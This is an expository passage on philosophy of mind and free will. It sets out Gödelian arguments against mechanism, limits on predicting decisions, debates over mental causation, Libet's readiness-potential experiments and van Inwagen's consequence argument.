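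People do seem to know that some simple systems are consistent. But a system that could produce everything a human mathematician can would be enormously complicated, and nobody could see just by looking at it that it never leads to a contradiction. Very good logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. We also can't assume that our own beliefs are consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if we are machines, our inability to prove that we are consistent is what we should expect.

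Lucas answered the charge that people are inconsistent. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. People don't accept every statement, and when they notice that they have contradicted themselves, they give something up. Lucas inferred that our inconsistencies are only mistakes and that we are fundamentally consistent.

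A machine could correct its own mistakes, as people do, and Turing had already said so. In a 1947 lecture, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He returned to this in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951 that a journal printed in 1996. A machine that must never be wrong will sometimes give no answer where a mathematician would give one, though the mathematician will get some answers wrong. Turing thought that mathematicians had to run this risk to sometimes find an entirely new method, and a machine that ran it too could succeed in the same way.

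Turing's 1950 paper helps to explain why Lucas's argument does not apply to a machine that guesses and corrects itself. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to follow its rules, from errors of conclusion, in which it follows its rules and prints something false. A machine could follow its table of rules perfectly and still print guesses, some of which it later withdraws. In his first premise, Lucas confuses these rules with the statements the machine prints. The rules are as exact as any formal system, but the printed statements are not theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem sets no limit on which truths the machine might print.

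Turing also noted that a person who outwits one machine has beaten only that machine, and that another might be cleverer. Lucas replied that he did not need to beat them all at once, because if the mind can defeat each machine that anyone proposes, it is not identical to any of them. But we can't always tell whether a proposed machine is consistent, as his reply requires.

People also have blind spots like the one Gödel found in formal systems. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered Lucas a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas's mind works on different principles from everyone else's.

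### Penrose and the oracles

The British mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His later version uses Turing's work on halting. Penrose numbers all the computations that take a single number as input and writes C_q(n) for computation number q with input n. He then supposes that an algorithm, A, contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Given q and n, A stops only if it has established that C_q(n) never stops.

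If we always give A the same number twice, A(n, n) is itself a computation with a single input, so it is somewhere on the list. Call its number k. Then

A(k, k) = C_k(k).

If A(k, k) stops, it has established that C_k(k) never stops. But A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation, so if A makes no mistakes, that computation cannot stop. We have worked out that C_k(k) runs forever, which A can never establish, so A does not contain all our methods after all.

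Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound, that is, free from mistakes. The words "could know" are essential because we worked out that C_k(k) runs for ever only by assuming that A is sound. The argument is therefore compatible with an algorithm in our brains that makes mistakes, or one that is sound but far too complicated for anyone to check. Penrose found both possibilities implausible. He proposed that brains use some physical process that no computer can simulate, probably one connected with quantum mechanics and gravity, but nobody has found such a process.

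Copeland also objects that Penrose's argument works almost unchanged against O-machines, as Penrose admitted. If the argument is sound, mathematicians surpass a machine with an oracle for the halting function, a machine with a second oracle that solves the halting problem for machines with the first, and so on upwards. Penrose called this rather alarming and said he would not blame readers who lost faith in his argument at that point. He suggested that human understanding might be different from all these machines without being more powerful than them, but did not explain how. An argument that puts ordinary mathematicians beyond all these imaginary machines probably has a false premise, most likely the assumption that mathematicians could recognise their own methods as sound.

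Even if the argument succeeded, it would support free will less than Lucas hoped, because a process can be uncomputable and still be determined. An O-machine's table, tape and oracle determine its next step at every stage, although no Turing machine can compute in general what it will do. If a brain worked this way, its past would still fix each of its choices.

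## If a mind is a computation, can its choices be predicted?

If the brain is deterministic and a computer could simulate it, then someone with the right program, who knew the exact state of a person's brain and surroundings, could predict what the person would do next. In practice there would be serious obstacles, and several writers have suggested that one or another of these obstacles explains free will, or at least why we believe in it.

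### Small errors that grow

Laplace's intelligence knew where everything was, but real instruments always leave some error, which a chaotic system soon magnifies. The doubling map shows how quickly this can happen. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), 0.4, 0.8, and 0.6 again. Each step is fully determined, but it also doubles any error in the starting number. If we know that number to within 10⁻¹⁵, the error after n steps is 10⁻¹⁵ × 2ⁿ. After 40 steps the error is only about 0.001, but after 50 it is about 1.1, which is more than the whole range, so the forecast is worthless. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

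Chaos in classical physics is still deterministic. This is the usual reply to people who hope that chaos in the brain might account for free will, and Aaronson (2013) accepts it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a long essay on physics and free will. The weather is also chaotic, and people don't generally think it has free will.

A deterministic machine can also look random without being chaotic. In 1948 Turing described one that uses the digits of π instead of dice to make its choices. An observer who did not know this would see no pattern, but the builder could predict every choice. Proudfoot argues that, for Turing, whether something has free will depends partly on how we respond to it. Turing had said the same of intelligence, since we are less inclined to call something intelligent if we can explain and predict its behaviour. This may well describe how people judge free will,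 but it would be odd if a person lost their free will because someone else found out how their brain works.

### Telling someone what they will do

A forecast can also fail because the person hears it. Here is a complete program for choosing a direction:

- If the forecast is "left", go right.
- If the forecast is "right", go left.

If a program always does the opposite of the forecast it is given, every forecast given to it will be false, including any revised one. The program is still deterministic, and an observer who knows which forecast it received can predict exactly what it will do.

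*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses an agent of this kind to argue that no algorithm can predict in general how agents will behave. The argument is strongest if the agent can run the algorithm on itself, because it can then learn the forecast without being told.

The British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay made a subtler argument about people in 1960. He assumed that what a person believes depends on the state of their brain, so believing a forecast changes the brain it describes. A forecaster might allow for this and find a forecast that would be true if the person believed it. But if the person did not believe it, their brain would be in a different state and the forecast would be wrong, so rejecting it would not be a mistake. MacKay concluded that even if the brain is entirely mechanical, there is no forecast of a choice that the chooser would be wrong to reject. He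 called this logical indeterminacy.

MacKay's argument works well for a forecast of someone's entire brain state. It is less convincing for a forecast that someone will have tea this afternoon, which may come true whether or not they believe it. Aaronson points out that a forecaster can seal the prediction in an envelope and let the person open it after acting. He thinks that if the envelopes were always right, they would change people's view of themselves about as much as hearing the forecasts in advance.

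### What Lloyd proved

The American physicist Seth Lloyd tried to make MacKay's idea mathematically precise in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He considers "deciders", which answer yes or no to a problem, and assumes that a Turing machine could simulate them. He first adapts Turing's proof about halting to show that no program can determine, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will answer and what its answer will be.

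Real decisions usually have a deadline, so Lloyd then gives each decider a time limit and counts silence as a no. His second proof works roughly like this:

1. Number all the deciders that keep to the limit, and number the problems too.
2. Suppose that a forecasting program can work out any decider's answer to any problem within the same limit.
3. Use it to build a contrary decider. Given problem k, this one works out what decider k would answer to problem k, and gives the opposite answer.
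4. The contrary decider also keeps to the limit, so it is somewhere on the list. Say it is number 7.
5. Given problem 7, it works out its own answer and gives the opposite, which is impossible.

So no such forecasting program exists. A general method for predicting deciders can exist, but it must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. Lloyd also shows that a decider able to simulate itself cannot always learn its decision sooner by doing so than by simply deciding.

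Lloyd infers that most people think they have free will because they cannot know in general what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding, even if that process is deterministic. He leaves open whether the belief is correct. A compatibilist can say that his results justify a central feature of free will, and an incompatibilist can say that they explain the illusion of free will.

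Lloyd's proofs show only that a method meant for *every* decider will be slow in some cases. They don't support his broader claim that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computing as we do, because a forecaster who is interested in one person doesn't need a method that works for everyone. Lloyd gives a good example. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along that he would.

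Not knowing the outcome is also probably not what makes us feel free. I don't know what 4,731 times 89 is until I work it out, but I don't feel that the answer is up to me.

The "Turing test" of Lloyd's title is a set of four questions to ask oneself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions? Lloyd expects anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself, but he thinks a phone's operating system could pass. He notes that a trivial device could be wired to give the right answers, and that passing does not require consciousness. Passing is not evidence of freedom, because the test is about whether one believes one is free.

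### Processes with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a century without working out its position on every day in between. The doubling map is chaotic, but it has a shortcut too. If we start from exactly 0.3, the values that follow repeat every four steps, so the millionth step gives 0.8.

Stephen Wolfram thinks that many processes have no such shortcut, and he calls them computationally irreducible. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each row from the one before. In the automaton he calls Rule 30, a cell in the new row is black if exactly one of these is true of the old row:

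- the cell's left neighbour was black;
- the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) was black.

If the first row has a single black cell, and we write 1 for black and 0 for white, the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. It continues with no obvious pattern, and Wolfram found no way to get the millionth entry without producing the rows before it. We know the starting row exactly, so we don't have to measure anything.

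Zwirn and Delahaye formally defined computational irreducibility in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). Roughly, a process is irreducible if computing its nth state requires much the same steps as computing all the earlier states. They prove that no computation of the nth state of such a process can be faster than simulating the process. But it is hard to say which processes are irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that the answer depends on how one represents the problem.

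Wolfram strongly suspects that the brain is computationally irreducible, and he called this "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller (2021) agree in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, and they use a story about breakfast to argue that whether a will is free cannot depend on how quickly its choices can be predicted.

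John, a cook, has thousands of dishes to choose from. This morning he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned him and his flat, and locked the scan in a safe with a computer that simulates both. If the computer is fast, it predicts the omelette before he makes it. If it is slow, it finishes after breakfast, and the scientists open the safe later to show him the result. In both cases it uses only information from the previous night. Krumm and Müller argue that we should therefore reach the same conclusion about John's free will in both cases. This seems right, and it means that Lloyd's time limits and Wolfram's missing shortcuts are irrelevant to whether John has free will.

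Krumm and Müller think we should ask instead whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts of his wife to predict his choice correctly. If it predicted the omelette by some unrelated method, John might reasonably worry that those thoughts had nothing to do with his choice. If every successful simulation must contain a close copy of them, he has a better claim to be the source of the choice. Krumm and Müller conjecture that most computations can't be simulated without such a copy, but they have not proved it. Even a proof would not have satisfied Kant, since the past would still have determined John's thoughts.

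### Copying a mind

Unlike Krumm and Müller, Aaronson thinks that good enough prediction would count against free will. He imagines a machine that predicts all of Alice's choices, or gives their exact probabilities where physics allows nothing better. If someone built it, he would find it hard to see why we should still say that Alice has free will. Such a machine would respond to every situation just as Alice does, so no test could distinguish it from a second Alice.

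A digital program does the same thing each time it runs from the same saved state with the same inputs, so anyone who has both can predict what it will do by running a copy first. If a scanner could copy people as well, we could send someone to Mars by radioing the data and building a new body there, but we would then have to decide what to do with the original on Earth.

So Aaronson asks whether the laws of physics allow anyone to copy a brain without destroying it. He knows of no principle in classical physics that forbids this, but in quantum mechanics there is the no-cloning theorem. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a combination of two states, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose that a machine correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩. Because the laws of quantum mechanics are linear, it must turn the combination into

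a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

but two separate copies of the combination would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

These are the same only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every possible state. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because measurement disturbs it and reveals very little about a and b.

This protects a brain from copying only if quantum details affect what the brain does. Aaronson conjectures that they might. Some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", could have reached us from the early universe without any large-scale event along the way that would have let a forecaster work them out. A photon in such a state might disturb a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell, making the cell fire when it otherwise would not have. Other cells could then amplify the effect until it changed a decision.

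Nobody could know even the odds of such a decision. Aaronson insists on this because he thinks a choice with known odds is no freer than the decay of a radioactive atom. He also suggests that we could regard the decision as settling what the earlier quantum state had been, since no record exists to contradict this. He is sceptical of the whole picture, and claims only that it is coherent and that experiments could count against it.

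Aaronson's freebit proposal has several weak points, most of which he raises himself. It is unclear where the freebits would come from. Most of the light that reaches us is from the Sun, a large-scale source that a forecaster could study. The cosmic background radiation is a better candidate, but it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and the hot matter that emitted it may also count as a large-scale source. Someone deep in a mine, shielded from this radiation, would seem to lose their freedom until they came back up. The freebits would also have to affect the brain within something like seconds and leave no other traces for a forecaster to read. And if everything relevant to thought happens on a much larger scale than these quantum effects, a scanner could copy all of it and ignore the rest.

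In the objection that Aaronson takes most seriously, a deterministic AI system that converses as well as a person uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties between equally good options. If nobody can give odds for the gerbil's movements, the AI counts as free on his account. If someone unplugs the box, the AI stops being free, although it reasons exactly as before. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to replace, while a brain's unpredictable part may be impossible to separate from its thinking.

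That may be a reason to expect brains to be harder to copy than programs, but it does not explain how the unpredictable part helps anyone choose. In van Inwagen's example, Alice lied in about half the replays, which looked like luck, and it would still look like luck if nobody could say how often she would lie. Aaronson can answer that he claims only that unpredictability is necessary for free will, not that it is sufficient, but we would still need a reason to think it is necessary.

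### Predicting people who have reasons

People are often easy to predict. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked users to press G or H in any order they liked. It guessed each next key from patterns in their earlier choices, and was regularly right about 70% of the time. He does not think this level of accuracy threatens free will. He would worry only about a machine that could predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets.

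The philosopher Christian List thinks that even reliable prediction doesn't threaten free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses himself as an example. He prefers not to drink alcohol, so he always orders a soft drink at restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know his reasons. In his view, he could still order wine, and the choice is up to him. If he ordered at random, his friends would be worse at predicting his order, but he would have no more control over it.

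A forecast in a sealed envelope has no effect on List's order, so he would still ask for a soft drink because he prefers it. This is true whether the forecast came from a friend or from Aaronson's machine, although Aaronson could say that List's friends know one habit, while his machine would predict everything List will ever do and might do so by simulating every atom in the room, without considering List's reasons. An incompatibilist may object that the past fixed List's preference, but this objection would be just as strong if nobody could have predicted his order.

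## If the brain is a mechanism, do reasons and intentions do any work?

If the motions of atoms fully account for what List says to the waiter, it is hard to see what his preference for soft drinks adds. This worry remains even if some of the motions happen by chance.

### Huxley's steam whistle

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought that conscious wishes have no effect on what we do. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he agreed with Descartes that animals are automata, but thought they were conscious ones. He accepted that changes in the nerves cause feelings, as a pinprick shows, but saw no evidence that feelings cause changes in the nerves. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain, and with it (he assumed) its consciousness, still hops and swims. Huxley compared an animal's consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which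 accompanies the engine's work but does not affect its machinery. He believed that the same is true of people, and that the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the brain state that causes the act. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism.

Huxley's human evidence came from a French soldier with a head wound, who had spells in which he seemed unaware of most of his surroundings. During one, he began a letter on a stack of paper, and his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet. The soldier kept writing each time as if nothing had happened. He signed the fifth sheet, which was otherwise blank, then went back to the top and put in corrections where the words would have been.

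Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the soldier was unconscious. If he was unconscious, the case shows that a person can write a letter without consciousness. But someone fully awake would have noticed that the words were gone, so people seem to act differently when awareness is missing. Huxley could reply that the soldier acted differently because his brain was working differently. Since he thought that each conscious state is caused by a brain state, no observation of behaviour could prove him wrong.

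The American psychologist William James raised a different problem in 1879. Burns hurt and food is pleasant, which makes sense if pain and pleasure help guide our behavior. If feelings did nothing, natural selection could not have matched them to what is good or bad for us, and the match would be a coincidence.

Huxley still said that people and animals have free will. In his example, a greyhound chasing a hare is free because it is doing what it wants, and it stops being free when a leash holds it back. This resembles Hobbes's view, but Hobbes thought that desires move the body. In Huxley's account, the sight of the hare causes both the desire and the running, but the desire does not cause the running, so the greyhound's freedom is only a match between what it wants and what it does.

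### A man, a ladder and a hat

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm extended the worry from consciousness to purposes of every kind. His "mechanism" was narrower than the general view of nature. He imagined a complete science of the nervous system that gave a sufficient cause for every bodily movement not due to an outside force, without mentioning anyone's aims.

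In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and the man climbs a ladder to get it. We would ordinarily explain this as follows:

- If a man wants his hat back and believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb it, provided nothing interferes.
- This man wanted his hat, had that belief, and nothing interfered.
- So he climbed the ladder.

The finished science would explain it differently:

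- Whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m.
- This man had structure S and was in state q.
- So he made movement m.

Malcolm pointed out that experiments could refute the law about state q, but not the principle about the hat. If a man had a ladder, no fear of heights and nothing else to stop him, but stayed on the ground, we would say he did not really want the hat. The principle is true because of what "want" means, so neuroscience could never show that it is false, only that it never applies to anyone.

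Malcolm thought a finished science of the brain would show that wanting his hat did not cause the man to climb the ladder. He argued that because brain state q was enough to send the man up, he would have climbed in just the same way even if he had not wanted the hat.

A person's reasons can make a difference to what he does even if the mechanism of his brain fully explains it. If a man who climbed up to get his hat had not wanted it, his brain would probably have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground. Similarly, electric currents fully account for the 12 that a calculator shows when it adds 7 and 5, but the calculator would have shown 2 if it had been subtracting.

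Malcolm considered the reply that the man's intention is his brain state. He rejected it as meaningless, because he could not see how anyone would discover where in the brain an intention is. But physicists accepted that heat is the motion of particles because the motion explains what heat does, not because they had first located the heat and then the motion.

Malcolm's objection to views like Huxley's is better. If the brain causes intentions and movements separately, then everyone's brain might always produce climbing together with an intention *not* to climb. Malcolm thought this was absurd, because tending to do something is part of intending to do it.

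In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he was not entirely convinced by his own argument. He hoped the paper would provoke someone to show how both explanations could be true of the same movements.

### One chess computer, three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), tried to show this. He began with a case that makes Malcolm's view attractive. A man seems normal except that he never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and someone else thinks the man has made a bet. Then a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and we drop both explanations.

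Dennett thought that cases like this mislead us because the physical explanation is short and describes a breakdown. If a physiologist instead gave us twenty volumes explaining how a healthy man's brain controls his behaviour, they would not necessarily show that he lacked reasons.

To show how the two kinds of explanation fit together, Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. Suppose a pawn is attacking the computer's queen.

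- **The physical stance.** We find out the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to work out what the machine will print. This would take impossibly long, but it would work in principle.
- **The design stance.** We read the program. It might count a queen as nine points and a pawn as one, look a few moves ahead, and choose the move that leads to the best total. We can then work out its move without knowing what the circuits are made of, as long as the machine is in working order.
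- **The intentional stance.** We treat the computer as wanting to win and as knowing where the pieces are. Losing a queen to a pawn is usually a disaster, so we expect it to move the queen or take the pawn.

The three stances can lead to the same prediction, but they assume different things. The intentional stance assumes that the computer will do something sensible, so it fails if the program has a blind spot. The design stance assumes that nothing is broken. The physical stance assumes neither, so it is the one to use if the machine has been damaged, for example by spilled water. But leaving out an assumption doesn't show that it is false. A physicist who traces the currents without asking whether the move is good has not shown that the move is bad or that the computer had no strategy.

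The intentional stance can seem too easy to adopt, since we could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees and closes a switch because it believes the room is colder. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes limiting the stance to cases where it adds something to a mechanical explanation. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single physiological explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, but saying that the animal wants food does. A thermostat always closes its switch by the same simple mechanism, so saying what it wants adds nothing.

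Dennett's stances show that we can explain a system's behavior both mechanically and by reasons, but not that the reasons cause anything. He treats the success of the intentional stance as a practical matter, which we can settle without asking whether a computer really has beliefs. Someone could accept his account and still think that the circuits or neurons alone cause the behavior.

### Kim's exclusion argument

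The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued for this conclusion in several books and papers, including *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He was criticising philosophers who think that the mind depends entirely on the brain but is not identical to it. His argument, applied to raising an arm, runs as follows:

1. A person's intention to raise an arm depends on the state of their brain, but is not the same thing as that state.
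2. If a bodily movement has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. If a movement has one sufficient cause, nothing else that happens at the same time also causes it, unless the movement is overdetermined. (A death is overdetermined if two bullets hit the victim at once and either would have killed him.)
4. Our movements are not overdetermined in this way every time we act.
5. So the brain state causes the arm to rise, and the intention does not.

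Kim's argument is harder to answer than Malcolm's. Kim could agree that the arm would have stayed down without the intention, because the brain would then have been in a different state. He would still say that the brain state alone made the arm rise.

Kim himself wanted to give up the first premise. If an intention is a physical state that plays a certain role, it cannot compete with that state. Many philosophers resist this because any of several different brain states can be enough for having the same intention. Two people who intend to vote yes are unlikely to have exactly the same neurons firing, and the same is true of one person on two different days. Kim thought we could deal with intentions and beliefs by identifying the physical state that plays the role in each case. He doubted that this would work for the way pain feels, so in his view Huxley may have been right about feelings.

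### What does the arm's movement vary with?

Christian List and the Australian philosopher Peter Menzies rejected the third premise in a paper of 2009. They thought that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. List gives the conditions for a mental state to be a difference-making cause of an action:

- If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
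- If the person had the mental state in other, similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. The exact state of her brain, N1, realises her intention. Two slightly different states, N2 and N3, would also have realised it, perhaps with a few neurons firing a little later. Any of the three would have made her arm go up.

We can now ask what would have happened without the intention, and what would have happened without N1.

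| Suppose she had lacked | Her brain would have been in | Her arm would have |
|---|---|---|
| The intention | a state that does not realise it | stayed down |
| The exact state N1 | N2 or N3 | gone up |

The intention meets both conditions. N1, the exact neural state, does not, because without it her brain would most likely have been in a very similar state, and she would still have voted. So the intention, rather than N1, is the difference-making cause of her raising her arm.

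Which cause makes the difference depends on the effect we want to explain. If we ask why her hand followed one exact path, the difference-making cause may be N1, since N2 would have moved the hand slightly differently. List and Menzies therefore did not claim that the difference-making cause is always mental.

Huxley's whistle fails their test because its sound makes no difference to the wheels. If someone stuffs a rag into the whistle, the locomotive runs as before. But nobody can remove the committee member's intention without changing her brain, because her brain state realises the intention rather than merely producing it as a by-product.

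List adds that it is usually easier to change what people do by giving them information or motives than by acting on their brains directly. For example, someone who wanted the committee member to vote no would do better to give her an argument than to try to change her brain activity directly.

The main objection is that something can make a difference without producing anything. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, his failure made a difference, since the plant would have lived if he had watered it. But his failure did not physically produce the death; the drying out of the plant's cells did. Kim was concerned with causes that produce their effects. The committee member's intention might likewise make a difference to her arm, while neurons and muscles alone produce its movement.

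One answer is that Kim's reasoning would imply that neurons cause nothing either. A neural state depends on the particles that make up the neurons, so if the particles are a sufficient cause of the movement, the neurons contribute nothing further. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has. A ten-kilogram table, for example, has effects that no single atom in it could have. But the atoms together also weigh ten kilograms, so it is unclear why the table should keep its causal powers if the intention does not. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, List says that if only the finest level of description were real, universities, unemployment and war would be unreal too.

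This does not prove that intentions produce movements. But when we ask why she voted yes, or what would have changed her vote, we want to know what her vote varied with, and her intention is a better answer than N1. The objection matters more to someone who thinks an intention should add its own force to the forces in the brain. List and Menzies do not claim that it does, and a mechanist should not expect it to.

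Their reply also does little to refute Huxley's original claim, because the intention could make this difference whether or not the committee member was conscious of it.

### Libet's clock

In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment that many people took as evidence that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything. Five students watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

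Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements. It is hard to see in a single recording because of the brain's other activity, so Libet averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time. When the students said that they had not planned when to move, the average times were roughly these:

| Time before the muscle became active | Event |
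|---|---|
| 550 milliseconds | The readiness potential begins |
| 200 milliseconds | The student first feels the urge to move, according to their report |

Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to act. He still thought people could veto the movement in the time that remained. *Fear of Mechanism* objects that the veto may have unconscious neural causes of its own, which would make it another part of the mechanism. It also calls Libet's main finding unsurprising, because if consciousness depends on the brain, we should expect other brain activity to come before it.

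It is also doubtful that the readiness potential marks the start of an act, because Libet averaged only the stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement. If a river's level goes up and down at random and we average the records of the hour before each flood, the average will rise towards the flood even if nothing an hour earlier had determined that the river would flood.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene built a model on this idea in 2012. Let x be the level of activity in the parts of the brain that prepare a movement. In each short time Δt, x changes by

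Δx = (I − kx)Δt + random noise

where I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to take part, and kx is a leak that grows with x. The push and the leak balance when x = I/k, which is just below the threshold for moving. The level then drifts up and down near the threshold until the noise happens to carry it across, and the person moves. When the researchers averaged the simulated activity before each crossing, the curve looked like the readiness potential. According to the model, the brain commits itself to moving only when the level crosses the threshold, which is about when people report the urge.

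A new prediction from the model was that people who sometimes hear a click and have to move at once should respond faster when the level is already high by chance. The researchers tested this and found that a slow build-up, like the start of a readiness potential, preceded the fastest responses. The build-up began before the click, which came at an unpredictable time, so it could not have been preparation for responding to the click.

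Later experiments have also weakened Libet's conclusion. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect readiness potentials as they happened and signal to people to stop. People could cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun, so the potential does not make movement inevitable. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. They found readiness potentials when the choice did not affect what the charities received, but not when it decided where a large donation would go.

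Neuroscientists have not agreed on what the readiness potential is. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in patients awaiting surgery for epilepsy. They could predict a movement with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the moment the patients said they felt the urge to move. Either a slow drift of neural activity towards a threshold or early preparation for the movement might explain some of this. In a 2021 review, Schurger and three colleagues argued that researchers should reassess the potential's relevance to free will given what they now know about it.

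Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so the experiment could not show whether reasons affect the timing. They did have a reason to flex their wrists at some point, because they had agreed to take part, and they would not have done so otherwise. Maoz's results do not show that important choices lack earlier causes in the brain. If the brain weighs reasons, it must be active before the choice.

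### Does mechanism undermine itself?

Some critics argue that if mechanism were true, nobody could have good grounds for believing it. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1927 that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thoughts, he had no reason to think his beliefs were true, and so no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms. C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer, developed the argument in *Miracles* (1947). He pointed out that we stop trusting a man's opinion that a dog is dangerous once we learn that it comes only from a childhood terror of dogs. Lewis thought that if nature is all there is, every belief has irrational causes like this, including the belief that nature is all there is.

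The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club in 1948, saying that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Terror and wishful thinking are irrational causes, and we distrust them because we know that they often lead to false beliefs. The firing of a neuron is non-rational, and we have no such evidence against neurons in general. She also pointed out that an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, which we can check whatever caused someone to write the argument down.

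Lewis rewrote the chapter for an edition of 1960. Haldane had withdrawn his own argument in 1954.

Malcolm's version of the argument does not depend on whether our beliefs are reliable. Asserting something is an intentional act. If mechanism means that nobody has intentions, then nobody can assert anything, and anyone who asserted mechanism would prove it false by doing so. He compared this to saying "I am unconscious", which I cannot say truthfully. But someone else could truthfully say that I am unconscious, whereas nobody could truthfully assert mechanism. Malcolm accepted that this does not make mechanism false, since a world of mechanisms could exist with nobody in it to describe it. But his argument depends on the claim that a complete neural explanation excludes intentions, which he had not established.

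Dennett used a desk calculator to make a point much like Anscombe's. Given the way it works, the calculator has to display 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, and this casts no doubt on the answer. He also held that arguments can affect a chain of causes. A spoken argument moves the air and the listener's eardrums, and it has further effects deep in the brain.

Lewis's revised chapter contains a better challenge. To know a conclusion by reasoning, a person must believe it *because* it follows from the premises, rather than reach it by luck. Lewis thought that a complete physical explanation leaves no room for believing something for that reason.

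A jammed calculator that always shows 108 is also right about 18 times 6. But if someone multiplies 18 by 7, it still shows 108, while a working calculator shows 126. Physics fully explains both machines, but only the working one gives answers that vary with the sum. A man who keeps his opinion of the dog after its owner shows him that it has no teeth is like the jammed calculator. Someone who would have drawn a different conclusion from different premises believes their conclusion because of the premises, in the same sense that the committee member raised her arm because of her intention.

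## If every choice is determined, can anyone be free?

The committee member raised her arm because she intended to vote yes. But if determinism is true, the state of the world long before her birth settled both the intention and the vote. Kant thought this would take away her freedom, but Hobbes and Hume thought it would not. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used more exact arguments to find out where the two sides disagree.

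### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen gave the best-known modern argument for incompatibilism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, he argued, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born isn't up to us, and neither are the laws. So their consequences, including our acts, aren't up to us either.

To state this exactly, van Inwagen wrote Np for "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". He used two rules:

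- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- **Beta:** if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

The argument depends mostly on Beta, which seems obviously right. For example, nobody has a choice about whether the sun will burn out, or about whether life on Earth will end if it does, so nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth will end.

Let P be the complete state of the world at some time before people existed, L the laws of nature, and V the statement that the committee member votes yes.

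1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, then V is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P, then if L then V. (This is step 1 rearranged.)
3. N(if P, then if L then V). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. NP. (Nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if L then V). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. NL. (Nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. NV. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

So she had no choice about her vote, and the same reasoning applies to everything anyone does.

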